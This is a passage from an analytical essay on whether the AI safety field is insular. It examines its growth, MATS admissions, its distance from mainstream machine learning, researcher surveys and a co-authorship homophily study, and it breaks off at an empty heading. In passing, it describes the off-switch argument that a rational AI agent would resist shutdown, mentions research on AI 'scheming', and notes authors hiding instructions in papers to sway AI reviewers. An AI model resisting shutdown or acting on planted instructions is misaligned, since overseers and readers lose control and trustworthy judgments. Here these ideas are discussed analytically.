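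A 2019 study by Feng Shi and three colleagues offers stronger support for political diversity. It found that Wikipedia articles on both politics and science were of higher quality when their editors included people from both political sides. These editors argued more, but they could use Wikipedia's written rules to settle disputes. A politically divided safety team without such rules might argue more without producing better work.

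### Hong and Page's theorem

A mathematical result from 2004 seems to offer a more general reason to want diversity. Lu Hong and Scott Page imagined people searching for the highest of 2,000 points of random height on a ring. Each searcher has three step lengths, such as 1, 5 and 11, looks that many points ahead, moves whenever a point is higher, and stops when none is. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

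In one set of simulations, ten searchers picked at random reached an average height of about 94.5 out of 100, and the ten who did best alone reached about 92.6. The best searchers had similar step lengths, so they got stuck at the same points. Hong and Page then proved a general version, which assumes that no searcher makes the result worse, that none always finds the top alone, and that from any lower point some searcher in the pool can find a higher one. Under these assumptions, if the pool is large enough, a randomly chosen group will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individuals.

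Abigail Thompson, a mathematician, objected in 2014 that the theorem assumes its conclusion. The pool may contain many copies of each searcher. When the pool is large enough, the group of the best searchers consists entirely of copies of one searcher, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random group includes every kind of searcher needed to find the best solution, so the theorem compares one method with all the methods together. Thompson also attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity.

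The philosopher Daniel Singer answered her second point in 2019 with simulations in which diversity itself produced the advantage. Her first point still holds, and Singer's own work with Patrick Grim and others limits the result further. When neighbouring points on the ring have similar heights, so that skill in one part carries over to the next, groups of the best searchers can win. Nobody knows which kind of ring AI safety resembles. The theorem illustrates how ten excellent applicants can achieve little more than one if they all attack problems in the same way, but it cannot show that a funder should prefer random applicants to strong ones.

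### Which kinds of sameness matter

Similarity in discipline and moral outlook is the most concerning, because both affect which alternatives people think of. The harm should also depend on the question. Five computer scientists may be the right people to find a bug in a safety test, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the test measures anything that would matter in a hospital or a court. A shared commitment to consequentialism makes little difference when looking for the bug, but it matters a great deal on a grant panel weighing people alive now against people in the far future.

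Political sameness is mainly a worry when members advise on laws or predict what governments will do. The shortage of women is the field's best-documented difference from AI research at large, but there is only weak evidence that it harms decisions by itself. It may still be unfair, and may mean the field has overlooked good researchers. A group could test how alike its members are by listing the five assumptions its current project depends on and counting how many members would bet against any of them.

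## Rapid growth after 2022 in headcounts

Most people working on AI safety in 2025 had probably joined the field in the previous three years. Descriptions of it as a small circle where everyone knows everyone may therefore be out of date. The newcomers may also have made the field less uniform, but only if they arrived with different assumptions and kept them.

### The counts

In a 2022 EA Forum post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had about 400 full-time-equivalent workers. He repeated the estimate in September 2025 and got about 1,100.

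| Year | Technical research | Policy, governance and advocacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |

For the 2025 total, McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to list about 70 technical and nearly 50 non-technical organisations. He then used each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people there worked on AI safety. For Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the figure rose from about five in the 2022 discussion under his post to 25 in his 2025 list. A member of the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would make about six, so the apparent fivefold growth may come entirely from a looser definition of a safety researcher.

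McAleese's figures for individual years are even less reliable. He assumed that every organisation had always had its present number of staff, so his curves, which go back to 2010, include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from the year it opened. His curve for technical researchers shows about 50 people in 2015. Someone who was in the field then remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high.

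A researcher at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, not everyone who works on AI safety. The count misses academics who work on safety without using the label and many Chinese groups, although it includes a team of ten at Peking University. Company staff are also hard to count, because someone with the title of language model researcher who spends half the week on alignment methods would not appear. Most of the missing people probably have weak ties to the community, so the count overstates the older core's share of the field.

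Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS, estimated the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents in an undated comment that gives no method. The difference from 1,100 could reflect growth since 2025, a wider definition or both, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

### How many are new, and how many know one another

If the field had 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, at least 700 of the 1,100, or 64 per cent, joined in between. The share is higher if anyone left, and some people surely did, since the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. The 64 per cent still holds if both totals are too low by the same proportion. But McAleese's first count left out some organisations that already existed in 2022 and that he included in the second. If he missed 200 people in the first count, the minimum share of newcomers falls to 45 per cent.

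Growth also makes it harder for members to know one another. Suppose, for illustration, that each person knows 50 colleagues in the field. In a field of 400, each person would know about 12.5 per cent of the others (50 ÷ 399). In a field of 1,100, the share would fall to about 4.5 per cent (50 ÷ 1,099). To keep it at 12.5 per cent, each person would have to know about 138 colleagues.

However, the figure would also be 4.5 per cent if the field consisted of 22 separate clusters of 50 people, with everyone in a cluster knowing each other. Janis's theory is about groups of that size or smaller. Growth therefore weakens the claim that the whole field is cohesive, but it is little evidence about whether any particular team or grant panel is.

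### Dilution or reproduction

Accounts differ on whether the growth made the field's opinions more varied. In one, newcomers arrived from industry, universities and government with their own habits and friends, and the original circle became a minority. In the other, most newcomers came through a few fellowships, where they read the same texts and learned from mentors already in the field, so the field grew without becoming more varied.

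The accounts differ mainly over how many newcomers share the older members' views. Suppose 80 per cent of the 400 people in the field in 2022 held a certain view about AI. If 40 per cent of the 700 newcomers held it, the share across the whole field would drop to 55 per cent. If selection and training raised the newcomers' figure to 70 per cent, the overall share would drop only to 74 per cent, a change a veteran would hardly notice.

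A survey could measure this directly by asking people when they entered the field and comparing earlier and later entrants' answers on topics such as AI timelines. Records of who gets into the field and where they go afterwards are a less direct test.

### Who gets in

MATS is the best-documented route into technical research. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 4 per cent in summer 2025.

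Two unsigned analyses give more detail about MATS admissions. Their figures are provisional because neither analysis is on the programme's website and their origin is unconfirmed. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports that completed applications rose from 1,184 to 2,210 over five cohorts, with dips along the way. The last of these cohorts, in summer 2026, had about 120 places.

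A low admission rate is compatible with both accounts. When 2,200 people apply for 120 places, the applicants can be far more varied than the people admitted, depending on what the selectors look for. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), the second analysis, describes how MATS scored applicants to its summer 2026 cohort from 0 to 100 on how closely their ordering of AI risks matched a reference answer. Mentors later put 15.1 per cent of the top-scoring fifth on their lists of preferred candidates, but only 3.8 per cent of the bottom fifth. The top fifth made up about a third of everyone listed, and the bottom fifth about a tenth.

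This looks like selection for agreement, and most of it happened before mentors saw the applications, because low scorers were less likely to reach the final stage. But high scorers may also know the subject well or reason carefully, which would help them in any admissions process. The link is also modest. A randomly chosen listed applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unlisted one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. How many kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had already taken part in made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that MATS mainly admits insiders.

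*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) invites outsiders to apply, including people with no machine learning experience and policy professionals with backgrounds in areas such as national security, cybersecurity and US-China relations. This is evidence of what the programme intends, but the backgrounds of the people it admitted would be better evidence of whether it brings in outsiders.

### Experienced outsiders

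Fellowships mostly train people early in their careers. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an article based on 25 interviews, looks at people who tried to enter the field later. Eighteen interviewees were professionals from fields such as law, government and consulting, averaging about 15 years of experience, and the other seven ran organisations or worked on recruitment in AI safety.

The interviews support the first half of the dilution account, since experienced people are arriving. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. But five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations found it hard to judge credentials from elsewhere. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience commented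 under the article that several people in the field had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work.

The sample probably exaggerates the difficulty. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, and people who had found safety jobs quickly had less reason to volunteer. A reader of that earlier article, *AI safety is maturing*, thought the preference for insiders was typical of a young community. If so, the preference may fade as organisations grow and hire recruiters who can assess unfamiliar backgrounds.

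One interviewee who had applied for jobs withheld criticism of an organisation's hiring because that organisation might also act as a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers. Newcomers in this position learn to be careful before they even join a team. Aldag and Fuller thought researchers mistook this kind of self-interested silence for groupthink.

### What training passes on

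The reproduction account holds only if a few people shape the training. MATS now has too many mentors to fit that account, since MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 100 mentors for 120 fellows. The mentors also come from more than one circle. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and METR, and from the RAND Corporation, a policy institute much older than the AI safety community. However, MATS can choose among those who offer to mentor. It accepted all of them in the summer of 2022 but only 27 per cent for the winter 2026 programme.

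The programmes also share leaders and advisers. Kidd, who organised a university effective altruism group before he helped start MATS, is a co-founder and board member of the London Initiative for Safe AI. He also sits on the board of Catalyze Impact, advises Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship, and recommends grants for the funding platform Manifund. A competent organiser in a small field can expect many such invitations, but if he had a mistaken idea of what makes a good researcher, it could affect several routes into the field at once. The same connections could also help widen recruitment, since he advises Black in AI Safety and Ethics.

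Fellows move between programmes, though perhaps less than critics would expect. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, another research programme. In governance, it found 13 who had gone directly between the fellowships run by ERA and by GovAI, a research centre. The six most common routes account for 58 moves, so most alumni took none of them. However, someone can learn the standard arguments in a single programme.

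The kind of researcher a programme trains may matter more than how many programmes each researcher attends. MATS mainly produces what it calls iterators, who develop existing lines of research through experiments. The share of fellows who are especially good at connecting ideas and starting new lines of research has probably fallen, although their number may have risen because cohorts are bigger. A field with many iterators can test its ideas thoroughly while still leaving earlier researchers to choose which ideas to test.

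### Where the alumni work

MATS reports that 446 fellows have passed through it in four years, and that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. If that rate applies to all 446, about 357 do, which would be almost a third of McAleese's 1,100 but only 9 to 18 per cent of Kidd's 2,000 to 4,000. One programme has trained a large part of the field if McAleese's total is right, but if Kidd's is, most people came in some other way, and the reproduction account would need an explanation of how they picked up the same views.

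Fellowships also lead directly to jobs with the organisations that supply the mentors. Anthropic told applicants for its fellowship that more than 40 per cent of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* gives a later range of 25 to 50 per cent. A fellow who hopes for such an offer spends four months working for people who may decide whether to make one, so it is harder to tell them that their research plan is mistaken.

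Alumni also start organisations, including Apollo Research and the interpretability groups Timaeus and Simplex. About 240 of the 620 technical staff McAleese listed in 2025 worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later. New organisations can pursue different ideas, but their founders may have learned the subject from the same mentors. Other alumni leave the core. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes one who had become a postdoctoral researcher on other topics, and another who had joined the Anthropic team that trains models from scratch.

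Nobody knows how far the programmes changed who works in the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that none of the programmes it audited had published evidence on whom employers would have hired without it. It also cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Even if some graduates are counted twice because they attend two programmes, many will have to work outside the field, and existing organisations will have chosen those who stay.

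### Governments and places outside the Bay Area

The growth of government bodies is the best evidence for dilution. McAleese counted 75 people at the British AI Security Institute, 50 at the European Union's AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All three opened in 2023 or later. Together they account for nearly a fifth of the 700 people the field gained.

Government jobs select people differently. Some require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, none of which depends on familiarity with AI safety writing such as *Superintelligence*. Civil servants also answer to ministers and auditors who have no stake in whether the AI safety community thinks well of itself. But the institutes need technical staff, some of whom come from the existing field. The British institute hosts MATS fellows, and the American centre hired Paul Christiano. An institute's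 staff may therefore include both career officials and people who have known one another since their first fellowship.

The headcounts do not record where people live. The British institute is in London, the EU's office is in Brussels, and much American policy work requires people to be in Washington, so the growth of policy work must have moved part of the field away from San Francisco. Training has spread less widely. MATS runs mainly in Berkeley and London, and Anthropic's fellows work in shared offices in the same two cities. Fellows in London and Berkeley may have different neighbours, but their mentors often come from the same set of organisations.

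Rapid growth reduces cohesion, but it may increase the risk from members who are unsure of themselves, which Leana and Baron both saw as a danger. If about two-thirds of the field arrived within three years, many of its teams consist largely of newcomers. A research lead could partly offset this by asking the newest member to criticise a plan before anyone senior speaks.

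## Separation from mainstream machine learning before and after ChatGPT

Most of the people best placed to tell AI safety researchers that they are wrong work in mainstream machine learning. They publish at the large conferences and have no tie to the safety community, so the field can almost triple in size while its researchers still hear little from them. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, most of them could ignore AI safety, and many safety researchers ignored them too. Relations between the two groups changed after the release, when anyone could see what a language model could do.

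### Before November 2022

The arguments about AI risk developed largely outside computer science departments. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, dates the first formal work to the 2000s, when much of the discussion took place in online communities and in new research centres such as Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Ajeya Cotra later criticised this kind of secrecy in her interview with McLean.

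Yudkowsky and Bostrom borrowed the idea of a rational agent from AI research and applied it to machines far beyond any that existed. Such an agent always picks the action with the highest expected value. According to an argument that Burden credits to Soares and colleagues, an agent with an off switch will resist shutdown if it values shutdown less than carrying on, and will try to make its operators press the switch if it values shutdown more. If it values both equally, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the result is less than excellent. The reasoning is careful, but nobody could test it on the kind of machine it describes. Meanwhile, machine learning was becoming more practical. From 2012, larger neural networks brought rapid gains, and researchers judged ideas mostly by whether they worked.

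David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who works on alignment, told Transformer that most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra compared their attitude to suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. Krueger has also written that some claims popular on LessWrong made established academics think its members were overconfident beginners. One such claim was that AIs might base their decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do.

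Surveys from the time suggest that opinion was more divided than this. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, two thirds considered the risk, as Stuart Russell had described it, at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36 per cent agreed and 64 per cent disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A safety researcher looking for a qualified, open-minded critic could therefore probably have found one.

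Some researchers did connect safety work to mainstream machine learning. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, recast safety concerns as problems that others could study through experiments. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase to clean faster. In another, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its vision. People could work on either problem without holding any view on superintelligence. Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, opened his centre at Berkeley the same year, which let doctoral students study alignment inside a conventional department.

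### Why safety researchers did not publish

In 2023 Krueger described on LessWrong how safety researchers outside universities had responded when he urged them to publish at machine learning conferences. According to Transformer's summary, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy with other things and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger was condensing a few conversations, so his account is not evidence of how common each reason was.

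The researchers' claim that they already knew everyone worth talking to comes closest to insulation. This is hard for them to check, because a researcher who has met only friendly specialists does not know which outsiders would have spotted her mistakes. Not knowing how to write a paper is easier to fix, since a team can find a co-author who does. Being busy overlaps with the time pressure of expecting advanced AI soon, but a lack of interest would remain even if the researchers expected it to take thirty years.

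Researchers' reluctance to write up results may be reasonable for each of them and still bad for the field. Suppose writing up a result takes a researcher a month and brings her benefits worth two weeks of work. It also saves two people she doesn't know from spending a month each repeating her research. She loses two weeks by publishing, although the field gains a month and a half overall. A funder could correct this by paying her for the month she spends writing.

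Defenders of the forums can reply that specialists in every field mostly talk to one another in their own vocabulary, and that translating everything for outsiders would slow them down. This is a good argument against submitting every idea to a conference, but a weaker one against submitting any. Krueger, writing as capybaralet, praised LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in *capybaralet's Shortform* and told readers interested in technical safety to learn about AI from other sources as well.

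### Peer review and forum review

A machine learning conference sends each paper to several researchers, who usually do not know whose work it is. They judge whether the result is new, whether the evidence supports it and whether the paper takes account of earlier work. Reviewers can get a paper rejected, so its authors have to answer objections they would rather ignore. The organisers choose the reviewers, so an author can't rely on being reviewed by friends.

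On a forum, people publish first, and criticism follows if anyone is interested. Transformer credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, quick, good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely offer. A reader can publicly point out an error within an hour, but the author can leave the objection unanswered, and the post stays up. Votes determine how many people see it, and on LessWrong a vote counts for more if it comes from a member with a long record of popular posts. The system therefore works best for catching mistakes that members already know how to recognise.

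Peer review in computer science often fails to meet its own standard. The work is hard and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to do it. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has condemned the practice and has also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable AI reviews. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that people have usually already seen the big conference papers on Twitter.

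Peer review can also be very slow. Grace and her colleagues released their 2023 survey of AI researchers as a preprint in January 2024. A journal published it in October 2025, ten months after they had collected the answers to their next survey.

Forums are worst at replacing the reader from a neighbouring field who knows that somebody has already done the work. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent or rediscover existing methods.

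Rediscovering a method wastes effort, and it can do more serious harm when the researcher doesn't learn the method's known weaknesses. For example, a trainee might test whether a language model keeps track of grammar by training a small program to read grammatical categories from the model's internal activity. Even if the program succeeds, it may have learned the grammar itself, or it may be reading information that the model never uses. Earlier users of the method warned about both problems, but a trainee who reinvents it won't have seen their warnings. It is unclear how often this happens in interpretability, since no count supports the complaint. The demand for supervisors has also drawn some language researchers into the field, where they can pass the warnings on.

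### After ChatGPT

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

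Both men have stayed involved. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him admitting that nobody knows how to estimate that chance.

After this, critics could no longer claim that nobody who understood neural networks took the danger seriously. But Hinton and Bengio joined the debate by agreeing with the community's main conclusion, so their arrival is weak evidence that outsiders were checking its work. People who signed the one-sentence statement were not endorsing any particular method or result.

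The subject also became respectable in universities. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. Silva classified about 3 per cent of a sample of conference papers as safety research, but the sample includes papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, so the figure does not measure how much the share grew.

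Researchers who attend the same events do not necessarily work together. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mostly through a conference that brings technical safety researchers together with people from other disciplines. Even in this group, the technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others and tended to value studies of human subjects less. The sample may understate the gap, because people who avoid other disciplines have less reason to attend such a conference.

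Much of the best-known safety research now comes from teams inside AI companies. Outsiders read it widely but cannot easily check it, because only the developers have full access to the leading models. The companies also restrict what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before release. Most of their comments concerned how a paper would look, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved.

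A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If that is typical, the company's filter holds back alarming results more than reassuring ones, the opposite of what critics of the safety community usually fear. The filter still cannot replace scientific review, because how a paper makes the company look does not show whether the paper is correct.

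### What other AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49 per cent of machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 wanted safety research to be prioritised more, rising to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. The figure reached 72 per cent in the next round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report published by Portfolio. Most of the rise came before ChatGPT, which was released after the 2022 round. However, only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022.

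Researchers' median estimate of the danger rose later, from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. They were asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The mean hardly changed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives it as 16.2 per cent for 2023, and Portfolio gives it as 18.3 per cent for 2024. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion in the middle of the group can double the median.

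Many of these researchers do not share the community's diagnosis, though. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. They were also split on the speed of progress, with 34 per cent most optimistic about faster progress and 34 per cent about slower. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the media outlet Cybernews, respondents were more likely to name misuse by people or economic and political effects than misalignment as the main danger. An outsider can want more safety research and still think the AI safety community is studying the wrong problem.

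The AI Impacts surveys also have low response rates, which fell from 17 per cent in 2022 to 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey suspected that unconcerned researchers had not bothered to open the survey. In 2024, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent or more. If none of the researchers who ignored the invitation agreed, the share among everyone invited would be about 5 per cent.

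That extreme case is unlikely. Grace and colleagues paid participants, told them little about the topic in advance and found no sign of a large bias. Only about a tenth of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so people already committed to worrying about it did not dominate the survey. But Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both funders of AI safety, funded the work, and a sceptic may want to see someone else replicate the result.

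### How well outsiders know the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether AI researchers know the arguments they accept or reject. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics. The table gives the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it. The last two rows are ordinary machine learning concepts, included for comparison.

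| Concept | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as their own survival | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
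| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing how many variables depend on one another | 41% | 44% |

The bottom rows show that many AI researchers are unfamiliar with specialised terms from their own subject. Researchers who don't recognise the term "instrumental convergence" may still have come across the idea. In the same survey, 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

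Field found that people who knew the safety concepts were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and suggested that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation for instrumental convergence was −.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Part of this correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were worried. Apparently only seven of them rated the statements, since all nine of their average scores are multiples of one-seventh.

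His own experiment gives the explanation little support. He gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a passage by Russell on alignment and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and the small shifts could have been due to chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached this stage. But the result leaves open the possibility that many sceptics would remain sceptical after learning the vocabulary, or that people learn it because they are already worried.

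Some 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often wastes time. Yet 35 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, the assumption that the off-switch argument was meant to refute. Evidently, they either had not heard the argument or were not persuaded by it.

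### Who avoided whom

Critics of the community can argue that the separation arose because safety researchers avoided the people most likely to find fault with them, citing Krueger's conversations, MIRI's secrecy and the complaint about rediscovery. Defenders can answer that academics treated safety researchers as cranks, so submitting a paper meant months of work on something whose premise the reviewer would reject.

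Krueger's view falls between the two. In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, he says that the existential safety community and machine learning researchers each lack understanding of the other's perspective. These two failures can reinforce each other. Researchers who expect rejection write for a forum, where they develop their own vocabulary. Their work then looks stranger to reviewers, who become more likely to reject it.

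In surveys, two thirds of responding machine learning researchers already wanted more safety research by the summer of 2022, so hostility from the mainstream can explain only part of the safety community's continued distance from it. In Janis's theory, a group without qualified outside critics is insulated whether it drove them away or they never came.

### Being heard and being corrected

Contact with outsiders reduces insulation only if their criticism can change what the group thinks. Signatures, conference places and sympathetic survey answers show that outsiders have heard the community. Correction requires a safety researcher to withdraw a result, change a method or give up a line of work because of an outsider's objection. In his interview, even Krueger argued for more contact mainly so that outsiders would hear the community. He doubted that technical research would make AI safe enough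 and wanted academics to support decisions not to build or release certain systems.

Bo and colleagues write that AI safety has since broadened in response to critics who thought it ideologically uniform and too focused on technology, and they cite new work on technical governance and the safety of whole systems. This may be a case of the field correcting itself, but governments were also hiring and funding people for such work, which could have produced the same change without any critics. Adding new subjects also does not revise the field's older claims.

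Google DeepMind's partial withdrawal from mechanistic interpretability could be another example, but Transformer does not report why it happened, so language researchers' complaints may have played no part. A recent critique of research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, is a better test for the future because its writers take the risk seriously but object to the standard of evidence.

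An older change shows that the field can revise its assumptions. Burden describes how, in the years after 2014, researchers began to question the early picture of advanced AI and turned increasingly to experiments. Much of the pressure to change came from the success of neural networks, which gave researchers real systems to study. Correction that depends on such events may be too slow for a danger that people have to understand before it arrives.

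Explainable AI, a neighbouring field that builds tools to show users why a system gave a certain answer, is a clearer example of correction by people. Bo and colleagues recount that its researchers assumed explanations would help people work with AI. Experiments with users then found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. The tools had worked as designed, and the mistake became visible only when researchers tested them with users, which the tools' builders had largely not done.

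## Bibliometric and network measures of insularity

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, could test the claim that AI safety researchers have little contact with qualified outsiders. It uses records that anyone can count, whereas interviews and surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to tell. The largest study so far found a deep divide specifically between AI safety and AI ethics, though its main figure needs careful interpretation.

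### Co-authorship, citations and text

Two people who write a paper together have usually had to agree on its claims, so co-authorship is good evidence of close contact, but it misses looser contact, such as a safety researcher reading everything a critic publishes. Citations capture some of this contact, but a simple count doesn't distinguish praise from rebuttals or courtesies to friends. Text measures, which compare the words or topics of papers, can show that two groups study different things or that one group keeps returning to the same few ideas, but two people can write about the same subject for years without meeting.

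Network studies often begin with homophily, the share of ties that join people of the same kind. A high share means little unless it is compared with what chance would produce. If 90 per cent of the guests at a party are engineers and everyone picks a partner at random, about 82 per cent of the pairs will be two engineers or two non-engineers (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore compare the real network with a null model, a version that randomises the feature they want to test. Some null models keep every tie and shuffle the labels, such as profession, among the people, while others keep each person's number of ties but rewire them at random.

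### How Roytburg and Miller built their network

In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published since 2020 at 12 venues. Four of the venues were general AI and machine learning conferences, five covered natural language processing, and three specialised in ethics or trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics from surveys of each field, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one.

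They tested this filter on 225 papers they had labelled by hand and found false-positive rates of 41.3 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. To remove the false positives, they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller used a language model to choose which papers to keep, then used keywords to classify them as safety or ethics. Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of keywords it matched. A score of 1 counted as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. For example, a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75 and was mixed. Everyone who wrote a mixed paper was also classified as mixed, because Roytburg and Miller scored authors by combining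 all their papers.

In the author network, two people are linked if they wrote at least one of these papers together. Roytburg and Miller left out authors with only one paper because including them would have made the network too sparse to analyse. This removed 78 per cent of the authors and left 4,564, of whom 27 per cent were pure safety, 22 per cent pure ethics and 51 per cent mixed. Because AI safety has grown so fast, those left out probably include many of the field's newcomers.

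### What the 83.1 per cent counts

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaboration ties join authors of the same kind. The figure is 73.5 per cent for safety authors and 68.2 per cent for ethics authors, so it seems odd that the overall figure is higher than both.

The overall homophily figure is higher than either group's because a tie between a safety author and an ethics author lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the total. If 47 of 100 ties join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the groups, the safety figure is 47 of the 64 ties involving a safety author, or about 73 per cent. The ethics figure is 36 of the 53 ties involving an ethics author, or about 68 per cent, and the overall figure is 83 per cent. The same formula reproduces all the study's other overall homophily figures to within a tenth of a percentage point, so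 the calculation must have used two groups rather than three.

It is unclear how the calculation treated the mixed authors, who are the largest class. Leaving them out would not give 83.1 per cent if the labels work as described. A pure safety author has no ethics keyword in any paper, and a pure ethics author has no safety keyword, so they cannot have written one of these papers together. A network of only pure authors would therefore have 100 per cent homophily. The ties between the groups must involve mixed authors. Perhaps the calculation assigned each mixed author to the side with more keyword matches.

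The share of matches expected by chance also depends on the choice of groups. With three classes, random pairing would match authors of the same class about 38 per cent of the time (0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51²). With only the two pure classes, the figure is about 51 per cent, because 55 per cent of the pure authors are on the safety side. The 100 ties above give almost the same baseline, since safety authors also make up about 55 per cent of their endpoints. The fair baseline for the observed 83 per cent is therefore 51 per cent, which puts the network about two thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation.

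Even this overstates the separation, because the same papers determine both authors' labels and their ties. Suppose everyone chooses topics and colleagues at random. Each person writes three papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and is labelled by the majority. If two authors share one safety paper, each needs at least one more from their other two papers to be labelled a safety author, which has a probability of 0.75. Their labels will match 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), although neither has any preference.

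Shuffling the authors' labels would give a baseline of 50 per cent in this example, and the other 12.5 points would look like insularity. A fairer method would be to shuffle the papers' topics and then relabel the authors. Some of the separation would probably remain after this correction, since 83 per cent is well above the example's 62.5 per cent, but the published results don't show how much.

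### Distances and bridges

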